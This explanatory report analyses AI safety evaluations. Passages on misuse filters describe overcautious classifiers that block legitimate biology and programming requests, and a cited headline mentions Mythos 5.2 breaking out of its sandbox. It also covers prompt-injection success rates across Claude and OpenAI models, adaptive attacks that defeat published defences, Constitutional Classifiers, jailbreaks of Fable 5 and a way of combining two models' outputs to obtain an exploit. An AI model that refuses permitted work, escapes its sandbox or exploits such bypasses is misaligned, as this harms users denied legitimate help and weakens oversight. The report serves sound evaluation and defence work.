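| Browser | Opus 4.8 | Red-teamers' attacks, 129 scenarios | 10 | 31.5% / 62.8% | 0.5% / 3.9% |
| Browser | Opus 5 | Red-teamers' attacks, 129 scenarios | 10 | 3.70% / 8.5% | 0% / 0% |

Where Anthropic specifies it, the models were using extended thinking, which lets them reason at length before acting, except in Opus 4.6's browser result with safeguards. Extended thinking doesn't always help. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8's rate per attempt rose from 7.03% to 17.44% in coding when extended thinking was off, but fell from 31.5% to 17.8% in the browser.

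Safeguards help much more in some settings than in others. For Opus 4.8, they cut successful attempts by 98% in the browser, 70% in coding and 28% in computer use. In computer use, attackers succeeded at least once in 200 attempts in eight of 14 scenarios with safeguards, compared with seven without them. The additional scenario had only one successful attempt in 200, so the increase could easily be chance. Still, a safeguard that blocks many attempts may do little against an attacker who keeps trying.

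### What happens when a test becomes too easy

The attacker changed between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, so the coding rows don't form a trend, even though they seem to show the problem solved with Opus 4.6, back with Opus 4.8 and mostly solved again with Opus 5. Shade could no longer find attacks that worked on the latest models, and Gray Swan trained a stronger version against older ones. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic warns against comparing these results with those in earlier cards.

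The effect of a new attacker is clearest in computer use, because two versions of Shade attacked the same model, Opus 4.5. The first version had a success rate of 0%, with or without safeguards. Without safeguards, the stronger version succeeded in 28.0% of attempts, and in 78.6% of scenarios it succeeded at least once within 200 attempts.

In the earlier automated browser test, attacks on Opus 4.8 almost never succeeded. When professional red-teamers looked for new attacks in more complicated web environments, 31.5% of attempts succeeded. A test is called saturated when almost every model scores close to perfect on it. Developers can't use a saturated test to tell a good model from a better one, so they replace it with a harder test, and the published attack rate jumps.

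Anthropic has retired ART for this reason. Opus 4.8's rate on it was 9.6% within 100 attempts, down from 63% for Opus 4.5, but the two figures may cover different kinds of attack. The 9.6% covers only instructions hidden in outside material. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 has one chart for attacks of that kind and a second that adds jailbreaks and attacks typed directly to the model, and the 63% may come from the second chart.

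The Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which replaced ART, has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and covers coding, computer use and other tools. Gray Swan built it with Anthropic, other developers and the British and American government institutes that test AI. Anthropic reports the share of attacks that succeed within 15 attempts, compared with 100 for ART. Opus 4.8's rates of 5.5% on this benchmark and 9.6% on ART therefore come from tests with different attacks, scenarios and numbers of attempts.

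Less obvious changes in judging and safeguards also matter. The browser test for Opus 4.5 used another Claude model to judge whether an attack had worked, while later tests used a program that checks the result. In May 2026, with safeguards on, attacks worked against Opus 4.8 in five of the 129 browser environments. In July, with changed safeguards and auto mode on, they worked in only one.

News reports sometimes miss these differences. VentureBeat described an attack that always failed against Opus 4.6 in a coding environment but often succeeded when moved to a graphical computer-use environment. The computer-use test also had a stronger attacker, so comparing the results can't show how much of the increase in successful attacks came from the attacker and how much from the environment.

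Comparisons within one test are much more reliable. Without safeguards, the same attacks succeeded about a thirteenth as often per attempt against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8 in coding and computer use, and about a ninth as often in the browser. The improvement is real, but it is probably somewhat overstated in coding and the browser, because the attackers had developed their methods there against earlier models, and an attack tuned to one model tends to work less well on another. For a similar reason, Anthropic does not treat Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on the new benchmark as comparable with the others, since contestants had attacked that model directly while developing the attacks.

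### Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's models

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it includes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also calls the model more resistant to such attacks. However, the card's summary reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances.

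Text that users paste into their own messages may explain the regression. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists such text among the areas where the model behaves differently from Opus 5. If a user copies a stranger's email into the chat, any instructions in it arrive inside the user's message, and the model loses an important clue about who wrote them. A test with attacks only in web pages and tool results would not detect this weakness. The guide does not say that pasted text caused the regression, so the connection is a guess.

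Results for one model are poor evidence about another, even from the same company. Without safeguards, attacks worked in 11 of the 129 browser environments against Opus 5, nine against the smaller Sonnet 5 and 71 against Mythos 5. With auto mode, none worked against any of the three. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) explains that the two products share one underlying model. Someone deploying Fable 5.2 would therefore need results for that model and the safeguards around it, and could not rely on the absence of successful attacks against Opus 5 with auto mode.

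OpenAI has published less detail. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score from an internal test of known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and outside services. Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *GPT-5.5*, calls the card stingy compared with Anthropic's much longer ones. A single score can't show how the risk grows when an attacker keeps trying, and a test of known attacks is a poor guide to how the model will handle new ones.

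OpenAI added prompt injection results to the GPT-5.6 card in August 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a low failure rate when the attack arrives directly in the chat and a higher one when it arrives through tools and outside content. The higher rate is more relevant to browsing agents because the user is normally not the attacker.

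Gray Swan's new benchmark allows a comparison between companies:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include some. Those safeguards would have made the other companies' models look better, so they can't explain Claude's lead. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, the 3.1% rate would give a 38% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, but the measured figure was again much lower, at 20.0%.

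### Attackers who adapt

Most of these tests reuse attacks developed earlier, often against a different model, but a real attacker can study a defence and design an attack to beat it. To examine how much this matters, Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025). The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero.

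Some of the defences added warnings to the prompt or marked outside text as untrusted, some trained the model to resist attacks, and others used a separate filter to detect them. The researchers attacked the defences using automated search, reinforcement learning, methods that use a model's internal calculations, and human red-teamers. In each automated method, the attacker tries an input, measures how close it came to working and uses the result to choose the next one. Success rates rose above 90% for most of the 12 defences.

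The original near-zero rates may have been accurate for the attacks that the defences' designers had tried, but they did not hold against attackers who knew about the defence. Similarly, random noise in images did not affect a digit classifier, but deliberately chosen changes fooled it every time. The 90% figure also applies only to some attackers, namely those with many attempts, good feedback and, for some methods, access to the model's internals, and an ordinary criminal may have none of these.

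Anthropic considers its own tests harsher than real conditions because the attackers in them can practise on the exact scenario. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the victim has set up the agent, and repeated attempts increase the risk of detection. This argument is good for a private company system but weaker for a public browser agent, because the attacker can subscribe to the same product, practise on it privately and publish only the version that works. The victim would then see one attempt, but it could be far more likely to succeed than an average first attempt. The attacker would still have to guess what the victim's agent will be doing when it reads the page.

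A live contest comes closer to these conditions. Anthropic and Gray Swan held a one-week contest for Opus 4.8 in which red-teamers won prizes for successful attacks in 12 scenarios. They attacked the current models directly but did not know which model was which. Opus 4.8 did worse than the older Opus 4.7 but better than Sonnet 4.6. When Opus 5 came out, Anthropic was still setting up an equivalent contest for it.

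### How much a result of zero can establish

With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in the 129 browser environments. If these count as independent trials, the rule of three makes this result compatible with an attacker succeeding at least once in ten attempts in up to about 2.3% of similar environments. This is a reason for caution about the suggestion in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* that the largest security problem of AI agents might be over.

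Counting all 1,290 attempts instead would lower the limit to about 0.23%, but only if attempts in the same environment were independent. The clustering in the other results shows that they are not. Anthropic also ran the test with and without extended thinking and got zero both times. The second run used the same 129 environments, so it adds little evidence about new ones.

A longer series of failed attacks gives a tighter limit. If people sent 6,000 attacks to a public assistant and all of them failed, the rule would give an upper limit of 0.05%. The attempts would again have to be independent, and they would not be if they came from a few hundred people who copied each other's ideas. Volunteers might also try less hard than a criminal with a valuable target.

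Both limits apply only to attackers like those in the test. The red-teamers had developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7, an older model, so the zero shows that attacks designed for that model fail against Opus 5 with auto mode on. It doesn't show how long someone would need to find a new attack that works. The test was harder than ordinary use in one respect, because Anthropic chose environments in which the agent always saw the attack.

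The zero success rate also applies only to the browser. In coding, with probes on, attacks still worked against Opus 5 in four of 40 scenarios. Four Signals' *Prompt Injection in Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (August 30, 2026) refers readers to a report on the site Embrace the Red about an attack on Anthropic's programming tool, but gives no success rate or number of attempts. If confirmed, the attack would not contradict the browser result, but it would be a reason not to apply that result to coding.

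### The dispute over an acceptable rate

Opinions differ on what to do about a failure rate that is low but not known to be zero. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. On this view, it resembles online fraud, which banks and email companies keep reducing without eliminating. A developer who accepts this has to choose a tolerable failure rate rather than wait for a perfect defence.

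Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet", in a remark that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. Willison, who named prompt injection in 2022, is much more cautious and advises developers not to let an agent that reads untrusted text take irreversible actions. A filter that stops 99% of attacks would be excellent if failures happened by chance, but attackers look for the other 1% and reuse whatever works.

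One reason to deploy these agents anyway is that most users rarely encounter an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that one page in 100,000 contains an attack and that an agent obeys 0.5% of the attacks it reads. A person whose agent reads 100 pages a day would then expect a successful attack about once in 550 years. Many people would accept that risk in return for hours of saved work.

At the same rate, the company that runs the agent should expect about 50 successful attacks a day across ten million such users. The frequency of attacks would also change, since criminals who found a working method would put it on more pages. An estimate based on today's web could therefore become badly wrong within days, much faster than the drift that affects medical models.

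Safeguards can also interrupt legitimate work by raising false alarms. When Anthropic updated its browser safeguards for Opus 4.6, successful attacks rose from one to three in 3,890 attempts, while false alarms in real use fell to a fifteenth of their earlier rate. The rise in attacks could be chance, but Anthropic evidently did not insist on the lowest attack rate it could get. It also accepted Opus 4.8, which had a slightly higher attack rate in coding than Opus 4.7 with safeguards on. In both cases, it said it believed the change struck a better balance between robustness and false alarms.

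### Limiting what a successful attack can do

An operator can reduce the expected harm without changing the attack success rate. If 0.5% of attacks succeed and the agent can pay out $10,000, each attempted attack costs $50 on average. A payment limit of $100 reduces this to 50 cents, the same reduction as making the model a hundred times less likely to fall for an attack. The limit also works against untested attacks, provided that ordinary software enforces it and the agent can't make many payments in a row.

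Anthropic considers prompt injection especially dangerous when an agent can both see private data and act on the user's behalf. An operator can give an agent only one of these abilities. An agent that reads strangers' web pages may not need access to the company's files, and one that sorts email can draft replies without permission to send them. If it has to send email, the software can restrict it to a fixed list of recipients.

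Sending data out is irreversible, like payments and deletions, because nobody can recall a confidential document once an outsider has a copy. Willison's advice therefore covers it too. An agent can sometimes send data out just by opening a web address that contains the data, so blocking only its "send" button would not prevent such leaks.

The software can ask the user to confirm actions that the agent must be able to take. For a payment, the request should show the recipient and amount from the pending transaction, because an agent that has followed an attacker's instructions may also describe the payment misleadingly. A user who has approved 50 harmless requests in a row may not read the next one, so it makes sense to ask only before the few actions that could do lasting damage.

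All these limits make the agent less useful, and the main disagreement is over whether to relax them as measured attack success rates fall. People who trust the low measured rates would gradually give agents more freedom, while Willison would keep irreversible actions out of reach whatever the rate. For drafts, searches and calendar entries, which a user can check and correct, the rates for the best current systems seem low enough. They seem much too high for unattended bank transfers, since blocking every attack in 129 test environments doesn't rule out attacks succeeding in one environment in 50.

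## Filters against misuse and the legitimate requests they block

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak, rather than the victim as in a prompt injection. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't always stop a determined user, so developers also add classifiers to their most capable models to screen requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. These classifiers also block some legitimate requests from biologists, doctors and programmers doing ordinary work.

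### One threshold for both errors

A classifier gives each request or answer a score for how harmful it seems, and the software blocks anything that scores above a decision threshold. Suppose a plain request for help with a weapon scores 0.9, and a user disguises it until it scores 0.6. At a threshold of 0.7 the disguised request gets through. At 0.5 the software blocks it, along with every harmless request that scores between 0.5 and 0.7. Reducing both kinds of error requires a classifier that scores disguised requests higher or harmless ones lower.

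*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trained such a filter. Anthropic first wrote a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to permit and restrict. In chemistry, for example, the rules permit explaining the properties of household chemicals and restrict help with acquiring controlled ones. A language model without safety training then wrote examples of permitted and restricted requests and answers. Software translated and reworded these examples and added known jailbreaks, and Anthropic trained the classifiers on the results. To cover a new threat, developers edit the rules and generate new examples.

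One classifier checked the user's input. A second checked the answer as the model wrote it, estimating at each token whether the whole answer would be harmful, and could stop the model mid-sentence.

### What the red-teamers found

Sharma and colleagues were mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on the great majority of questions in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a person without expertise needs detailed, correct answers about nearly all of them. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, getting ten answers would take about 200 attempts, which would give the developer many chances to notice. With a universal jailbreak, about ten attempts might be enough.

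Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype model protected by a classifier and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got it to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One apparent success came from a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

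The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests, so Sharma and colleagues built a more practical version. In automated tests it refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power. The 3,000 hours apply to the prototype and the 0.38 points to the later version, so quoting them together would make the trade-off look better than the tests showed.

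Later attacks got past this design because each classifier checked only part of the conversation, and a request or an answer can look harmless on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the request. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got more than five of eight dangerous questions answered with half the detail an unprotected model would give.

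| Filter | Attack queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The rate halved, but the counts are small. If the first two filters were equally vulnerable, the exchange classifier would still do this much better by chance about a quarter of the time. The effort attackers needed is further evidence for the new design. They found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight questions with the old filter, after an average of 27 hours each, and only one with the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

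The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the old pair because it read everything twice. The two-stage version is cheaper because a small classifier screens all traffic and passes only about a tenth of it to a better one. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing but doesn't block the request, so the first stage can be set to flag exchanges on weaker evidence. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, like those Anthropic uses against prompt injection, and the whole filter costs less than a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier. If the old pair added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, the final version adds roughly 1%.

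The final version flagged 0.05% of real traffic, and more than 1,700 hours of attacks produced no universal jailbreak. That result depends on who carries out the attacks. Participants in the bounty programme also failed to get the two-stage version to answer all eight questions in full detail, but experts outside the programme succeeded with substantial effort and automated tools. Jailbreaks can also make a model less competent, which limits what the attacker gains. Of the methods Cunningham and colleagues examined, one cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74.2% to 49%, and another cut it to 32.3%.

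### Ten million requests

Even a low refusal rate blocks many legitimate requests when traffic is heavy. If a system receives ten million harmless requests in a day, a filter that blocks 0.05% of them stops 5,000, and one that blocks 0.38% stops 38,000. If the day's traffic also contains 100 dangerous requests and either filter catches 95 of them, fewer than 2% of its blocks are correct, compared with about 12% of the alerts from the original sepsis alarm.

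The average also doesn't show which users are blocked. If all 5,000 blocks fell on biologists, who sent 20,000 of the ten million requests, a quarter of their requests would fail and no other users would be affected.

In their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues set the main classifier's threshold to block 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how many attacks got through. In effect, they fixed the rate of false positives and accepted whatever rate of misses resulted. This is reasonable when a miss does limited damage, but harder to defend when a miss could contribute to mass harm, because weighing errors by the harm they do then favours blocking even requests that are almost certainly innocent.

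Suppose that lowering a filter's threshold would block one more dangerous answer and 5,000 more harmless requests a day. The change is worthwhile if missing a dangerous answer is more than 5,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless request. Few people would think so if the answer explained how to cheat in an exam. But if it helped with a weapon that could kill 10,000 people, and had a one in 100,000 chance of leading to an attack, the expected loss would be 0.1 deaths a day. Most people would consider that worse than 5,000 interrupted conversations.

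The weak point in this estimate is the one-in-100,000 chance, which is invented because nobody can measure the real one. If the chance were one in a billion, the expected loss would be one death in about 270 years, and the lower threshold would look excessive. The chance also depends on what the attacker could have found elsewhere. If a textbook or another model gives the same answer, a miss adds very little risk.

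### The wider margin of 2026

Anthropic faced this choice with Claude Fable 5, which it released on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. When the classifiers block a request to Fable 5, an older, less capable Claude model answers instead.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. A jailbreak that slightly lowers a request's score may unlock something in the margin but nothing seriously dangerous. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. It expected the false positives to frustrate users, and accepted them to offer the model's other abilities widely.

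The margin was first tested within days, when Amazon researchers got around the safeguards and had Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12 the US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until July 1. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and concluded that the jailbreak had only reached into the margin. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

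Whether the filter had failed depended on whether any bypass counts as a failure or only one that gives attackers something new. Anthropic later drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks based on the second definition. Jailbreaks are rated on how far they take attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating whatever its other scores, so the same jailbreak is rated less severe as other models gain the same abilities.

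The biology filter was broader still. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked, because the model could significantly help someone trying to make a biological weapon. Harmful and useful work are hard to tell apart in this field. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. The alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while the classifier improved. Blocking biology queries gave other users earlier access but left biologists without the model's help on legitimate work.

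In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Most of the blocks at launch had therefore occurred because the first classifier was too crude. The retrained classifier still blocked requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, published on September 1, reports a "wider safety margin" in cybersecurity. Anthropic says it widened the margin because the model is more skilled at attacks, and that it will keep the margin while it works on the classifiers' robustness and false positives. Its card for Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, describes that model's cybersecurity margin as "temporarily wider". In biology, both models kept the expanded safeguards used for Fable 5.

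Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, despite its wider margin, partly because Anthropic now allowed everyone to search source code for vulnerabilities. It still blocked searching compiled programs for vulnerabilities, which attackers are more likely to need to do. Opus 5, which is less capable of attacks, was less likely than either model to block a harmless request.

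Outside tests give some support to the claim that the safeguards hold. Testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent over 6,500 requests without obtaining a working exploit from it alone. In four sessions they obtained one by combining its output with a weaker model's, which supplied the critical steps. Fable 5.1's contributions looked like ordinary programming or teaching material, so a threshold low enough to block them would also block much normal work.

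Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information from Fable 5.1 on two of 100 dual-use questions, which can serve harmless or harmful purposes, and on none of 100 harmful questions. By the rule of three, its true success rate on similar harmful questions could still be as high as 3%. SecurityWeek reported that an external bug bounty of over 1,000 hours had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

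### Objections from programmers and biologists

Anthropic concedes that many users, both security professionals and people with no interest in hacking, called Fable's safeguards overly broad. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, although the two are the same model. The cybersecurity safeguards had interrupted tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The problem had been worse in June. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, notes that the classifiers' trigger rate on one benchmark fell from 42% with Fable 5 to 5% with Opus 5.

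These scores are better evidence of harm to ordinary users than an overall refusal rate, because long programming tasks give the classifier many chances to wrongly flag a step. If each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged, independently of the others, a 50-step task has about a 5% chance of being interrupted.

In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a biologist complains about a refusal. A colleague wanted to know how a soap-like plant compound breaks open human cells in a patient's sample, which helps laboratories find the microbes in it. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while Opus 5 and four leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, answered. The colleague, an expert in the method, graded the best two open models' answers at 85% and Opus 5's at 75%. The blog also reports that earlier Claude models behaved erratically, refusing a question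 about the structure of DNA in the same week that they freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

This was one question with one grader, but SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows a similar problem on a larger scale. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had experts write 542 prompts in three tiers, covering topics to restrict, topics for verified researchers, and biology that should be open to everyone. One Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the benign prompts in October 2026 and 57% in early November. The experts deliberately wrote some of these prompts close to the boundary, so a typical student would meet fewer refusals. SecureBio also found that the same model can treat the same prompt differently on different days, so a refusal rate measured at launch can soon be out of date.

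The open-weight comparison is the most serious objection, since blocking an answer that anyone can get from a free model achieves almost nothing. It is convincing for the question about cells, but it doesn't show that open models could match Fable on the difficult steps of making a weapon, which are the filter's target. The classifier often can't distinguish these two kinds of question, and its margin then causes it to block both.

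### Vetted access and Fable 5.2

Often no classifier could tell a legitimate request from a malicious one, because the wording is the same. For example, a criminal may ask for a working exploit, and so may a penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its own systems. Anthropic says the two differ in who is doing the work and with whose permission, and neither is visible in the text.

Vetting users helps an operator estimate how likely a request is to come from an attacker. Suppose that attackers make one in 1,000 of the public's requests for an exploit, but only one in 100,000 of the requests from users whose identity and employer someone has checked. If allowing an attacker's request is about 10,000 times as bad as blocking a legitimate one, the operator should block requests when the chance that they come from an attacker is above about one in 10,000. It should therefore block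 the public's requests and allow those from vetted users, even when the wording is identical.

Anthropic offers the underlying model as Mythos to applicants who pass its Cyber Verification Program or Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) similarly includes trust-based access among the safeguards for its life-science model.

This answers the objection more fully for a hospital or a security firm than for a student, a hobbyist or a small laboratory that can't easily prove its purpose. Access can also arrive late. When Fable 5.1 came out, the cybersecurity programme did not yet include Mythos 5.1, so its members had to use Opus 5 for blocked work. Vetted accounts also create a new risk, because a thief or dishonest employee who gets hold of one faces weaker filters.

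The margin narrowed with Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that early tests showed about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, which implies that roughly three-quarters of the earlier blocks were for cybersecurity. Anthropic had also recently expanded both verification programmes. Fable still blocks penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research.

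Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, the improvement came from a better classifier and not just a higher threshold. A drop in the number of blocks isn't enough to confirm this, because a higher threshold alone would also reduce it.

The right margin also depends on what the model could do for an attacker. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold, which concerns help with novel weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees, but doubts that the tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability, and asks what result would have counted as crossing the threshold. If developers recognise such a jump late, they will have set the filter's threshold for a less dangerous model.

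### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A developer can count blocked requests in a day's traffic, but dangerous answers that get through may be too rare to show up in any test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each prompt by estimating its elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a given bad output. The model may refuse two prompts when each is tried once, even though one might produce the bad output once in a thousand tries and the other once in a billion.

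The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test prompt. Sampling thousands of answers per prompt is expensive, so the researchers mostly calculated the probability the model gave to a particular harmful text, which takes one pass through the model.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the share of prompts that score at least ψ.
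4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use, and convert the score back to a probability.

Suppose that the most dangerous 1 in 100 test prompts have an elicitation probability p of at least 1 in 10,000, and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 have at least 1 in 1,000. Between these points −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If the straight-line trend continues, it falls by another quarter with each further factor of ten in rarity, to 5.2 and then 3.9. The most dangerous 1 in 100,000 prompts should therefore have a probability of at least e^(−3.9), or about 2%. A test that tried each of 1,000 prompts once would probably have found nothing, but 100,000 such prompts are forecast to include about one that works at least once in every 50 tries.

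To find the chance of at least one bad output when people send n prompts once each, the researchers use the formula for repeated attacks, but give each prompt its own probability:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Even if every p is tiny, this can approach certainty when n is in the billions.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, using two Claude 3-generation models and their base versions. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

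The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were wrong by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, a factor of about 3,000. Some errors were this large partly because the line is based on only ten prompts, so one unusual prompt can tilt it.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of maximums, which shows that the upper tails of many distributions approach this shape. A sample of 1,000 prompts may not reach far enough into the tail for the shape to appear. The researchers also often used the probability of one harmful sentence or keyword to represent useful help, but a model could give the same help in other words.

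The method also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source and that attackers don't adapt. This suits ordinary misuse, where millions of people try similar things. A developer could use it to choose a threshold by forecasting how many harmful answers would pass the filter at each of two settings and comparing the difference with the number of extra harmless requests blocked. But prompts from someone who studies the filter and invents a universal jailbreak come from a different source. A trend fitted to failed attempts can't be used to predict a jailbreak that works almost every time, so developers still have to pay people to look for one.

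## Police face matching and the choice of a match threshold

A false alarm from a police face-matching system can lead officers to stop or investigate the wrong person, whereas one from a misuse filter usually denies somebody an answer. British police use face matching to look for wanted people in crowds and to identify people in crime footage. Both uses require somebody to set a match threshold, which is how alike two faces must be before the system reports a match. In 2024 police chiefs raised the threshold on a national database to reduce bias, then reversed the change a month later.

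### From two photographs to a score

A face-matching program finds the face in an image and uses a neural network to turn it into a list of numbers, often several hundred. Training adjusts the network until photographs of one person produce similar lists and photographs of different people produce dissimilar ones. The program then compares two lists, a and b. A common measure is cosine similarity:

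score = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in a. If each face had only two numbers, photographs that gave (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, while photographs that gave (3, 4) and (5, 0) would score 15/25, or 0.60. At a match threshold of 0.80, the program would report only the first pair as a match.

Each company's software scores matches on its own scale, so a threshold of 0.80 in one product may be stricter or looser than 0.80 in another. A score of 0.96 also doesn't mean a 96% chance that the two faces belong to the same person.

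No match threshold perfectly separates pictures of the same person from pictures of different people. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested software from the company NEC for the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. Apart from a pair of identical twins, the highest score between two different people was 0.653. In 13 of about 4,000 searches, the correct match scored lower than that, typically because of shadows or reflections in glasses. The twins scored between 0.7 and 0.8 against each other, which is normal for two pictures of the same person.

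### Scanning crowds and searching databases

In live use, cameras scan faces in a public place, and software compares each one with a watchlist of wanted people. If a similarity score passes the threshold, officers receive an alert within seconds and may stop the person. In retrospective use, an officer submits a still from a security camera, phone or doorbell, and the software returns the most similar faces from a stored database. A false match puts passers-by at risk in live use and people in the database at risk in retrospective use. A retrospective search can run without a threshold, but it then always returns someone, even if the person in the picture is not in the database.

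When few passers-by are wanted, most live alerts can be false even if the system rarely flags the wrong person. Suppose that 100,000 people walk past a camera and 10 of them are on the watchlist. If the system recognises 90% of wanted people and raises one false alert for every 5,000 others, officers get 9 correct alerts and about 20 false ones. Only 31% of the alerts are correct, although someone who is not on the watchlist has a 99.98% chance of walking past without triggering one. If 100 of the 100,000 were on the watchlist, there would be 90 correct alerts and still about 20 false ones, so 82% would be correct. Where the police put the camera can therefore affect the share of correct alerts as much as the software does.

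The same number of errors can give very different error rates, depending on the denominator. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a five-month live trial in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces and led to 122 arrests and nine incorrect alerts. That is one incorrect alert per 153,000 or so faces, but about 7% of all alerts if the only correct ones were the 122 that led to arrests. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated the error rate.

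### The 2023 test of live cameras

In the live part of the test, 405 people, mostly from acting agencies, joined the crowds at five police deployments in London and Cardiff in summer 2022. They walked past the cameras about 4,000 times. Mansfield replayed the video against a list that included their photographs to measure how often the software recognised them, and against 178,000 police photographs of other people to count false matches.

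| Threshold | Recognised | False matches, 178,000 images | Expected with 10,000 images | People falsely matched (Asian / Black / white) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | under 0.004% | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | under 0.004% | 0 / 1 / 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% | 2 / 4 / 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% | 4 / 11 / 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% | 8 / 22 / 3 |

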